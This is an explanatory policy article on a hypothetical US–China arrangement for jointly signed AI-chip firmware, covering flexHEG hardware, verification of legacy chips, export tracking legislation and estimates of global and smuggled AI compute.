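# AI chips without governance mechanisms and the risk of breakout from a US–China deal on jointly held chip keys

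## What jointly held chip keys would govern, and what they would leave out

Joint key custody is a hypothetical arms control arrangement between the United States and China. The firmware on AI chips, or the licence a chip needs to keep running, would be valid only if both governments had signed it, so neither could change the rules alone. Researchers have worked out much of how such chips could function. Their work also shows that the keys would constrain only chips that check for signatures. Manufacturers have already shipped millions of AI chips that do not.

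An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic inside neural networks, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Developers link thousands of them in a data centre to train a large model, then need more for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for governing AI through these chips: their supply chain is extremely concentrated, and frontier training takes huge quantities of them. Code and data are much harder to track because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

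### A chip that needs two signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls what the hardware may do. Chip makers usually sign it, using a private key (a long secret number) to compute a signature for each firmware file. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. If even one bit of the file has been changed, the check fails and the chip will not load it. Whoever holds the private key, today normally the manufacturer, therefore decides which firmware the chip runs.

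A jointly governed chip would store two public keys, an American one and a Chinese one, and load a file only if it carried a valid signature for each. The keys would be "jointly held" only in a loose sense, because Washington and Beijing would each keep a private key secret from the other. Either government could block an update by refusing to sign it. Petrie and colleagues describe a more general "k of n" rule, under which an update needs signatures from at least k of n authorised parties. Joint custody is the case where k and n are both two.

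A signature check is of little use if the chip's owner can bypass it, and here the owner may be a state with good laboratories. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to withstand such attempts. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the accelerator and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, which can inspect, block or encrypt it. If someone tries to cut into the enclosure, a detector triggers a mechanism that wipes the secrets on both chips and permanently disables the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

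The rules sit in the secure processor's firmware. They could cap the total computation in a training run, require a current licence for any computation above a certain size, or build a standard set of tests into every large run. They could also allow model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to leave the chip only in encrypted form, so that they work only on other chips of the same kind. None of this requires a connection to a government server. The owner could compile each update from open source code, and Petrie and colleagues think such chips could run in a facility with no outside network. That should make the scheme easier for a military or a secretive company to accept, but it also means neither government would learn any chip's location from the keys.

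Each side would still have to believe that the other had not doctored the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, suggest that each bloc could supply a security processor for every device, and that the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs disagreed. Inspectors would also pull finished devices at random, perhaps one in 1,000, for detailed testing. If someone slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance of at least one being in that sample would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For 300 devices the chance would be only 26%, so it makes sense that their scheme also has cameras and resident inspectors at the plants.

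### Three months at a time

Each update would carry an expiry date so that chip owners would have to keep installing the agreed rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, applied to two countries, the governments agree on a set of rules and sign the firmware that implements it. Once owners install the firmware, a clock inside each device counts down the lifetime specified in the update, which is three months in their example. Before the time runs out, the governments sign another update, with the same rules or new ones, and the count starts again. If no new signature arrives, the chip locks. Aarne and Petrie would give the first versions a shorter life, perhaps a month, so that engineers could patch bugs quickly.

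Locking the AI chips of two large economies because a negotiation overran would be harsh. One softer design would have an expired chip fall back to a permanent baseline ruleset, which might do nothing except limit how many chips can work together. That would stop frontier training while letting small jobs continue. Aarne and Petrie warn that a baseline ruleset would be technically very challenging in early versions of the technology, so the first treaty chips might well lock when they expire.

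Another way to soften the veto is to let some fraction of the signatories extend the current update when they cannot agree on the next one. That looks workable with seven signatories but mostly not with two, because a majority of two is two. If both must sign the extension, each still has a veto over the other's data centres, and if one signature is enough, either can keep the old rules in force for as long as it likes. Each version also creates its own way to cheat. Aarne and Petrie mention the option of embracing the veto, on the view that AI development of this consequence should need the consent of all the major powers. Neither government seems likely to take that view of its own data centres.

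### Chips without the lock

All of this happens inside the device, so a chip with ordinary firmware and no secure processor cannot detect a missing signature. It keeps running when an update lapses and the governed chips lock. The imbalance would be greatest at the start. Aarne and Petrie note that, under one version of the scheme, almost all of the world's computing power would be outside the restrictions when the restricted chips first came out.

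Chips without governance mechanisms would be irrelevant to a deal meant only to confirm that one company tests its models properly in one data centre. They would matter if the deal limited what either country may train anywhere, as a deal based on joint custody between rivals almost certainly would. Under such a limit, ungoverned compute could come from declared legacy chips, hidden stock or undeclared production, each of which calls for a different remedy.

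**Declared legacy chips** are ungoverned chips that predate the new requirement and have been reported by their holders. Each side would begin with a baseline declaration, an inventory that inspectors could later check against. Aarne and Petrie expect such a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. Inspectors could then make random visits to confirm that the chips were still there and had not been built into a larger cluster. The declared chips would still be unlocked, however. Aarne and Petrie say that manufacturers could "hopefully" recall and retrofit some fraction of them, and their caution is justified because these chips were made without the enclosure or the secure processor.

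**Hidden stock** consists of chips that one party leaves off its declaration and the other cannot locate. Some chips already lack accurate records. According to Aarne and Petrie, widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention after the United States closed a gap in its export rules in October 2023. They also concede that proving a government has no secret data centre would be very hard, because governments can pressure companies to falsify their records.

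**Undeclared production** means making AI chips, or parts for them, outside a party's declared production. Unlike the others, which are existing stocks, it would keep adding to the hidden stock after the census closed. Oversight would have to cover the fabrication plants and some of the machines inside them. The keys can lock a governed chip when a signature is missing, but as Aarne and Petrie point out, no comparable mechanism would stop a country with its own chip industry from building chips without the lock.

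Some chips are hard to classify. Gaming GPUs have come close to data centre chips in raw performance, so a treaty would have to specify whether it covers them. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, because there are too few to stockpile on the necessary scale and a single large buyer would be conspicuous. A governed chip whose owner has defeated the enclosure belongs in practice with the ungoverned ones, although the cause is a failure of the chip's protection rather than a gap in the treaty's coverage.

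Encrypting model weights would somewhat reduce the risk from ungoverned chips. If models trained on governed chips could run only on governed chips, a country with a hoard of ungoverned chips would have to train its own models before the hoard was much use. But this protection is brittle, because Aarne and Petrie think that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model, which the country could then run on its ungoverned chips without training anything.

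### Breakout, covert cheating and a unit for counting

Breakout means openly leaving or breaking the deal and using the available chips faster than the other side can respond. Suppose one government announces its withdrawal, sends the inspectors home and links its declared legacy chips into a single training run far above the agreed limit. The other government finds out the same day, but sanctions or a rival training run may take effect only after the run has finished.

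Covert cheating, which arms control writers also call sneakout, means using hidden chips while appearing to comply. The same government could instead stay in the deal, sign every quarterly update and open every declared site, while training the forbidden model in an undeclared converted warehouse. Both cases are hypothetical. Hidden chips work well for both breakout and covert cheating, while declared chips work well only for breakout, because the other side is watching them.

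Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to show how large either danger is. Analysts therefore use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses a mix of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The H100 is a data centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A thousand older chips, each 40% as fast, count as 400 H100e. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. The later H200, for example, calculates about as fast as an H100 but has much more memory, yet it still counts as roughly one H100e.

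### Where matters stand in late 2026

Governed chips good enough for a treaty are a research proposal. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought the research and development would probably take several years, and they were unsure how secure the result would be. They also described work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf components for under $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They offered it as a starting point for other researchers and did not claim it met their full security requirements.

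The diplomacy is less advanced than the engineering. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) give the dialogue different names. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

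Progress in the autumn was modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. None of the written statements from the meeting include the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The two leaders' fourth meeting of the year was due at the G20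 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Sky News Arabia, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, 2026).

These announcements deal with chips only in terms of who may buy them, and none covers firmware, signing keys or an inventory of chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including access to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own chip industry. If that effort succeeds, a custody deal would have to cover two supply chains, and the United States could no longer track China's chips through American companies' sales records.

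Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks that September's limited results may already be close to the most the US–China relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He may be right for now. If negotiators did one day get as far as keys, the cryptography would be the tractable part. Aarne and Petrie believe that registration and inspection could shrink the unaccounted compute until it was comparable to marginal sources such as consumer chips. That leaves open whether the remainder would be small enough for both countries to accept.

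## Whether existing chips can be brought under control

Nobody can retrofit the strongest kind of control to chips already in use. They lack the secure processor and the enclosure, so they will run without signatures until they wear out. Weaker controls are possible, such as sending a chip new firmware, fitting new hardware around it, or putting instruments and guards in the building where it runs. A deal could probably use some of each, but all of them depend on the chip's holder letting somebody near it.

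### New firmware for old chips

Chips already shipped without governance mechanisms still have some security features. Current data centre chips normally check their firmware's signature at start-up (secure boot). Nvidia's newest chips can also produce a signed report on their own state (attestation). According to Nvidia, software on the server collects measurements from the GPU, and the GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with reference values recorded when the company built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The technology comes from confidential computing, a group of features that let customers process data on rented machines without the machines' owners being able to read it.

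An inspector could use attestation to confirm that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product running firmware that Nvidia released. Attestation would not show whether the chip was being used for a permitted chatbot or a forbidden training run. It would also be unavailable on many older chips. In Nvidia's own monitoring service, attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200.

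In theory, Nvidia could turn such a chip into a governed one with a firmware update that required a licence signed by both the US and China and shut the chip down without one. But the owner would have to install the update, and a government that disliked the new rules could refuse. Its chips would keep running on their old firmware, which ordinarily has no expiry date. At best, inspectors could use attestation to find out which of the newer declared chips still ran the old version.

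The keys are also a problem, because existing Nvidia chips trust a key held by Nvidia, an American company. Cryptographers can split a signing key into two pieces so that both holders must take part in every signature, which would give the two governments joint custody without any change to the chips. But Beijing would have to believe that nobody in the United States had kept a copy of the whole key, and no one can prove that. Washington would have the same doubt about the keys to China's own chips.

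Aarne and Petrie expect the security of existing commercial chip designs to fall short in a treaty, because designers plan for less determined attackers, companies rush new chips to market at the expense of security testing, and most buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Cankaya points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal circuits, which are far simpler than an H100 with its 80 billion transistors.

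These judgements are based on design practice and history, and neither work tests whether a particular chip could withstand attack by a state's laboratories. The existing features might still do as a stopgap. Aarne and Petrie think an international body would start with a "better-than-nothing" standard built from existing technology while engineers worked on something stronger. That would be cheap and quick for declared chips whose owners want to show compliance, but it would do little against an owner who wanted to break the rules.

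### Software that reports where a chip is

Nvidia is rolling out software called Fleet Intelligence that monitors chips but does not lock them. Customers install a small program on the GPU's host server, which sends an inventory of the chips, along with their temperature, power use and errors, to an Nvidia cloud service. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said that the software was opt-in and could not modify the GPU, and that Nvidia's GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service is free, and the program's source code is open for owners to check.

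On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, which had been optional, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This would let the US Commerce Department audit which chips the companies held and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions of accelerators in use.

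Other methods of checking location are harder to fool. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours ping-based verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several landmarks together narrow the area further. CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged pings with physical inspections to follow up leads the most robust feasible combination. It put the cost at "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

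CSET assessed the tool for use against smugglers, and a treaty would require more of it. A ping can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says, and a chip that stops replying gives inspectors a reason to visit. But a chip in a facility with no outside connection cannot reply, and military data centres may well be built that way. CSET also proposes that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the landmarks. China is very unlikely to accept that for chips on its own territory, so a joint system would need landmarks that both sides could check.

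Congress is close to requiring location checks on American chip exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026. But on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

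The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers makes his account easier to believe.

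Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would cover chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On that wording, a legacy chip that has sat in a foreign data centre since 2024 would not be covered until it moved or changed hands, and a chip that never left the United States would never be covered.

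Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that periodic audits would count as a security mechanism, although predictable audits are much less useful than surprise ones. Stronger mechanisms could be about four years away, because the bill allows two years for an assessment and another two for any rule that follows. Another clause would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record made compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, because when the two sides exchanged baseline declarations, American negotiators could compare China's with the record.

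Nothing in the Act would let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster says he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence before connecting. This resembles joint key custody, except that China would have no key. Nvidia has long opposed such controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* compares them to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Requiring both governments to sign would answer part of that objection, since neither could use the switch alone, but it would not help if the switch had a flaw.

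### Recalling chips and sealing them in

A physical retrofit is the only method that might give jointly held keys effective control over an old chip. Technicians would seal the chip in an enclosure with a new secure processor, which would cut the chip off if the two governments stopped signing. The accelerator's own firmware could stay as it was, because a flexHEG keeps its rules in the separate processor.

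Aarne and Petrie hope to retrofit "some fraction" of the legacy stock, but they do not estimate the fraction or the cost. The fraction might be small because manufacturers packed these chips tightly onto boards, with cooling and very fast links to neighbouring chips, and left no room for an enclosure. The secure processor would also have to keep up with all those links. For new devices, Aarne and Petrie discuss a security overhead of perhaps 5% of the chip's cost, or 10% if each bloc supplies its own duplicate components. A retrofit would presumably cost more because a working server has to be taken apart, and the owner cannot use it in the meantime.

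Instead of relying on a neutral country, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have good reason to make them strong. They would not have each bloc build the other's secure processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in ways nobody had agreed to. Alternatively, each device could have two nested enclosures, one from each bloc.

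Someone would also have to watch the retrofit plant. The cameras and resident inspectors that Aarne and Petrie propose for factories would carry over fairly well, as would their tamper-evident packaging for shipments between sites. Old chips have a further disadvantage because inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, whereas a recalled one may have spent years with an owner who had reason to alter it.

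Even a partial retrofit would be useful. If governed devices were scarce, Aarne and Petrie would use them only to run safety tests on finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training. A country could then prove the test results for models it released. This would not limit what the country trained on chips that had not been retrofitted, and the owner could strongly influence which chips those were.

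Replacing existing chips might be better than retrofitting them, because destruction is much easier to verify than an enclosure. The holder would hand in old chips, receive new governed ones, and watch a trusted facility destroy the old ones, as Aarne and Petrie propose for governed devices that fail. The two governments would have to agree on who paid and wait until factories could supply enough governed chips.

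### Watching the building instead of the chip

Cankaya assumes that neither government will ever trust the other's AI chips, and so puts the controls outside the chips. The operators would divide a data centre into units that can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. For inference, a unit could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. Network taps would copy the traffic on the links. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use such taps, though not against owners with the resources of a state.

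For each batch of traffic, a tap would compute a hash, a short string that changes if any of the data change but does not reveal them. Only the hashes would leave the building, and the owner would keep the original data. Later, a foreign inspector would pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The owner would feed those data into a sealed group of at least three computers on the site, with one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party.

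These computers would first check that the data matched the hashes, then repeat the work. If the owner claimed that a batch was an approved model answering a customer's question, rerunning that model with the same settings should produce the same answer. Finally, the computers would screen the result for forbidden uses and release a short verdict if they all agreed. The inspector would learn whether the sample complied with the rules without seeing the model or the customer's question.

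Random sampling can be very sparse and still work, because a cheat has to escape detection every time. If a forbidden project involves a million workloads and the inspector samples one in 100,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%. This assumes that all the project's traffic passes through the taps and that the auditors recognise a violation when they see one. Cankaya admits that recognition is a weak point. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error, and an agreement that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon collapse. The two sides would need to learn the usual causes of false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate any other mismatches.

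The system also needs a well-guarded building, because the taps are useless if traffic can bypass them. Cankaya proposes that cameras or vetted guards record who enters and which devices they touch, and that sensors monitor for suspicious radio and acoustic signals. Inspectors would check the cabling and remove random components for examination. Optionally, they could also fill a machine's memory with random data and then query the contents to show that there was no room for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for a whole unit's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

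Training is harder to monitor than inference, which is a problem for a deal meant mainly to limit training. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data over their internal links. Inspectors would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap these links, which are so fast that engineers do not yet know whether simple optical splitters will work on them in realistic conditions.

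Restricting the connections between chips may be easier than monitoring the traffic on them. A large training run spreads one computation across thousands of chips that must constantly share results, while inference can often run within one unit. If the agreement allowed only slow connections between units, the owner could still serve customers but would struggle to train a frontier model. Inspectors could check much of this by looking at the cables. This restriction comes closer to enforcement than any other measure outside the chip, but it would stop working if someone rewired the units.

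Cankaya's design targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, the equipment would cost under $1 billion, ideally under $100 million. Most of the parts exist, but nobody has yet assembled the full system and tested it by attacking it. Cankaya lists the secure installation of the taps, their power supply and their alarm channel among the open problems.

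Jointly held keys would have a modest role here. The sealed computers could be set up to run only screening programs signed by both governments, so neither side could secretly change what the audit looked for. The keys would control the auditor's software, but the AI chips would keep running whether or not anyone signed.

Cankaya disagrees with Aarne and Petrie about where research should go. Cankaya would give very low priority to AI chips that two rivals can both trust, while Aarne and Petrie think a patient, open design process could produce much better ones than the market has. This disagreement hardly matters for the legacy stock, because the enclosures have not been built yet and those chips are already here. Aarne and Petrie rely on inspectors too, even for early flexHEG devices, since the first enclosures would not be perfectly tamper-proof.

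MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on the same approach. It would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls inside them. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ban but only 18 days to reach the approval threshold. The limit therefore helps prevent banned runs on small groups of unmonitored chips, but not all of the smaller runs that require approval.

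### Gaming cards

Consumer graphics cards are the hardest chips to retrofit because they are in millions of homes and no manufacturer has a list of who owns them. Aarne and Petrie consider a recall impractical. They also see little point in adding locks to new cards when so many old ones would remain in use. Most of the controls they propose against misuse are also poorly suited to consumer products.

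They argue that gaming cards should be exempt because nobody could stockpile enough of them unnoticed. This assumes that a government would have to gather the cards in one place, and they think training a frontier model across a large number of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Big companies already avoid gaming cards in their data centres for legal and practical reasons, even though the cards can offer more computing power for the money. If doubts arose, inspectors could ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Governments could also put a small tax on fast networking in consumer cards, since it is essential for training clusters but of little use to gamers.

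Aarne and Petrie partly rely on states making a "good faith effort" not to use consumer cards, which is strange in a deal designed for rivals that may cheat. Their argument therefore depends mostly on large purchases being noticed. That is a reasonable argument against the risk of a stockpile big enough for frontier training, but a much weaker one against the risk of a few thousand cards, which could still fine-tune a model or run a stolen one. Aarne and Petrie answer that governed chips would protect the weights, but one compromised device might defeat that safeguard.

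A sensible exemption would therefore cover a household with one gaming card, but the owner of a warehouse with 10,000 would have to declare it like any other data centre. If a gaming card computes a fifth as fast as an H100, 80 of them in one room reach the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Declared and hidden chips

With enough access, inspectors could verify that declared chips are where the owner says and that nobody has joined them into a larger cluster, and perhaps learn what the chips have been computing. But in a breakout, a government could disconnect the monitoring taps and restore the fast links between chips. Its old chips would then work exactly as before, while intact governed chips would lock when their last update expired.

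None of these controls work on hidden chips. Nobody can recall a chip or put a tap beside it without knowing where it is, and an owner who is hiding a chip will not install software that reports its location. Location checks may make chips harder to hide in future, because a registered chip that stops reporting at least leaves a gap in the records. If a chip was hidden before the records began, inspectors first have to find the building it is in. They can then monitor it like any declared chip, but it will still run without either government's signature unless a physical retrofit succeeds.

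## How many ungoverned chips exist and who holds them

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Practically all of these chips are ungoverned. Perhaps only 16 million H100s' worth were running by then, because new chips can take months to reach a working data centre.

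The count is already out of date. The five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At that pace, they would have added another 13.5 million by the end of September 2026. They probably added more, because Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October, up 110% from a year earlier. Epoch AI's breakdown by owner describes the end of 2025, so it understates what most large holders have today.

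### Working backwards from sales

Chip makers seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the number from their revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method for each maker. AMD, for example, disclosed more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024, and its main model sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000. If exactly $5 billion had come from that model alone, AMD would have shipped between 333,000 and 500,000 chips.

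AMD sold several models at different prices, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random but plausible values for each uncertain number. It reports the median and a range containing 90% of the results. It converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic.

For other chipmakers, You and colleagues used different methods. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, so they started from two campuses that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, which together held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged this to be about half of all Trainium2 chips and so estimated a total of 2.5 million, with 2 to 3 million plausible. For Huawei, they combined outside analysts' estimates.

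For most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. The database covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and goes back no further than 2022. It also doesn't account for chips wearing out, which should matter little while most of the chips are so new.

### The American companies

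According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100 equivalents, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had around 5 million, a quarter of the world's total. Its own chips, called TPUs, made up nearly 4 million of that, with an estimated range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Epoch AI estimates who bought Nvidia's chips by starting with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. It takes financial analysts' estimates of each customer's share and checks them against the companies' reported spending on equipment. Microsoft is the largest buyer by this estimate, with about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. The specialist cloud company CoreWeave had roughly 850,000 H100e, and Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000, nearly all on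 two campuses around Memphis, Tennessee.

The rest of Nvidia's output went to many smaller buyers. Most are probably small cloud companies. There are dozens of these, and many overlap with the national AI projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Such projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these smaller buyers. Most smuggled chips also seem to have passed through them.

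Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts each chip under the company that owns it, regardless of where the chip is or who rents it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, own very little of the compute they use. Oracle, an American company, owns a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that is used by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A baseline declaration would need a rule for whether to count such chips by owner, location or user.

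### What China's 5% leaves out

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About 400,000 H100e came from Nvidia chips bought legally, and about 700,000 came from Huawei's Ascend chips.

The estimate for Huawei is uncertain. Figures for its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). You et al. settled on about 800,000 and suggest that the lower figure might cover only chips made entirely in China, excluding those with parts Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It is also unclear whether the chips run as fast as specified.

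The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Huawei's smaller domestic competitors. The last group is the easiest to add. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, lists nine of these competitors, led by Alibaba's chip division. Together, the nine had sold about 200,000 H100e.

Counting in H100e also slightly understates China's holdings relative to those of the United States. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Because the H20 calculates slowly, these count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. If Beijing wanted to run a stolen model rather than train its own, its H20s would be more useful than the H100e table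 suggests.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One is based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, and the other on chips resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the estimates should roughly agree.

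Epoch AI collected allegations of chip diversion from indictments and news reports. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, although Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites.

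Neither case has been proved in court, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China. The Supermicro indictment alleges that most of the front company's purchases ended up in China, but it explicitly places only $510 million of servers there. Epoch AI reduces the alleged amounts to reflect such doubts, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates total chip diversion by scaling up from the known cases, and the scaling is mostly guesswork. It assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about 25% of the diversion, and considers 10% to 80% plausible, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the genuine known cases came to 150,000 H100e, a 10% detection rate would put the true total at 1.5 million, and an 80% rate would put it just under 190,000. Epoch AI estimates that 530,000 H100e have been diverted, with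 a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI's model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington had banned the H20 and the *Financial Times* found one dealer that had sold almost $400 million of chips. After adding some chips for buyers who do not use dealers, Epoch AI estimates a total of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

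The final estimate of 660,000 is an average of the two simulations, with more weight on diversion. Averaging also narrows the range, so the low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either simulation. The combined range is probably too narrow to rely on in a treaty because some of the same deals appear in both sets of evidence. A cautious negotiator would plan for a range of roughly 180,000 to 2.3 million.

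Two earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. The CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Their simulation covers shell companies that re-export small lots and cloud companies that act as fronts for large orders.

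ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure and reached 452,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Much of the gap between this and Epoch AI's 660,000 comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI counts about 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but over 50% more H100e, because it assumes that about half of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s.

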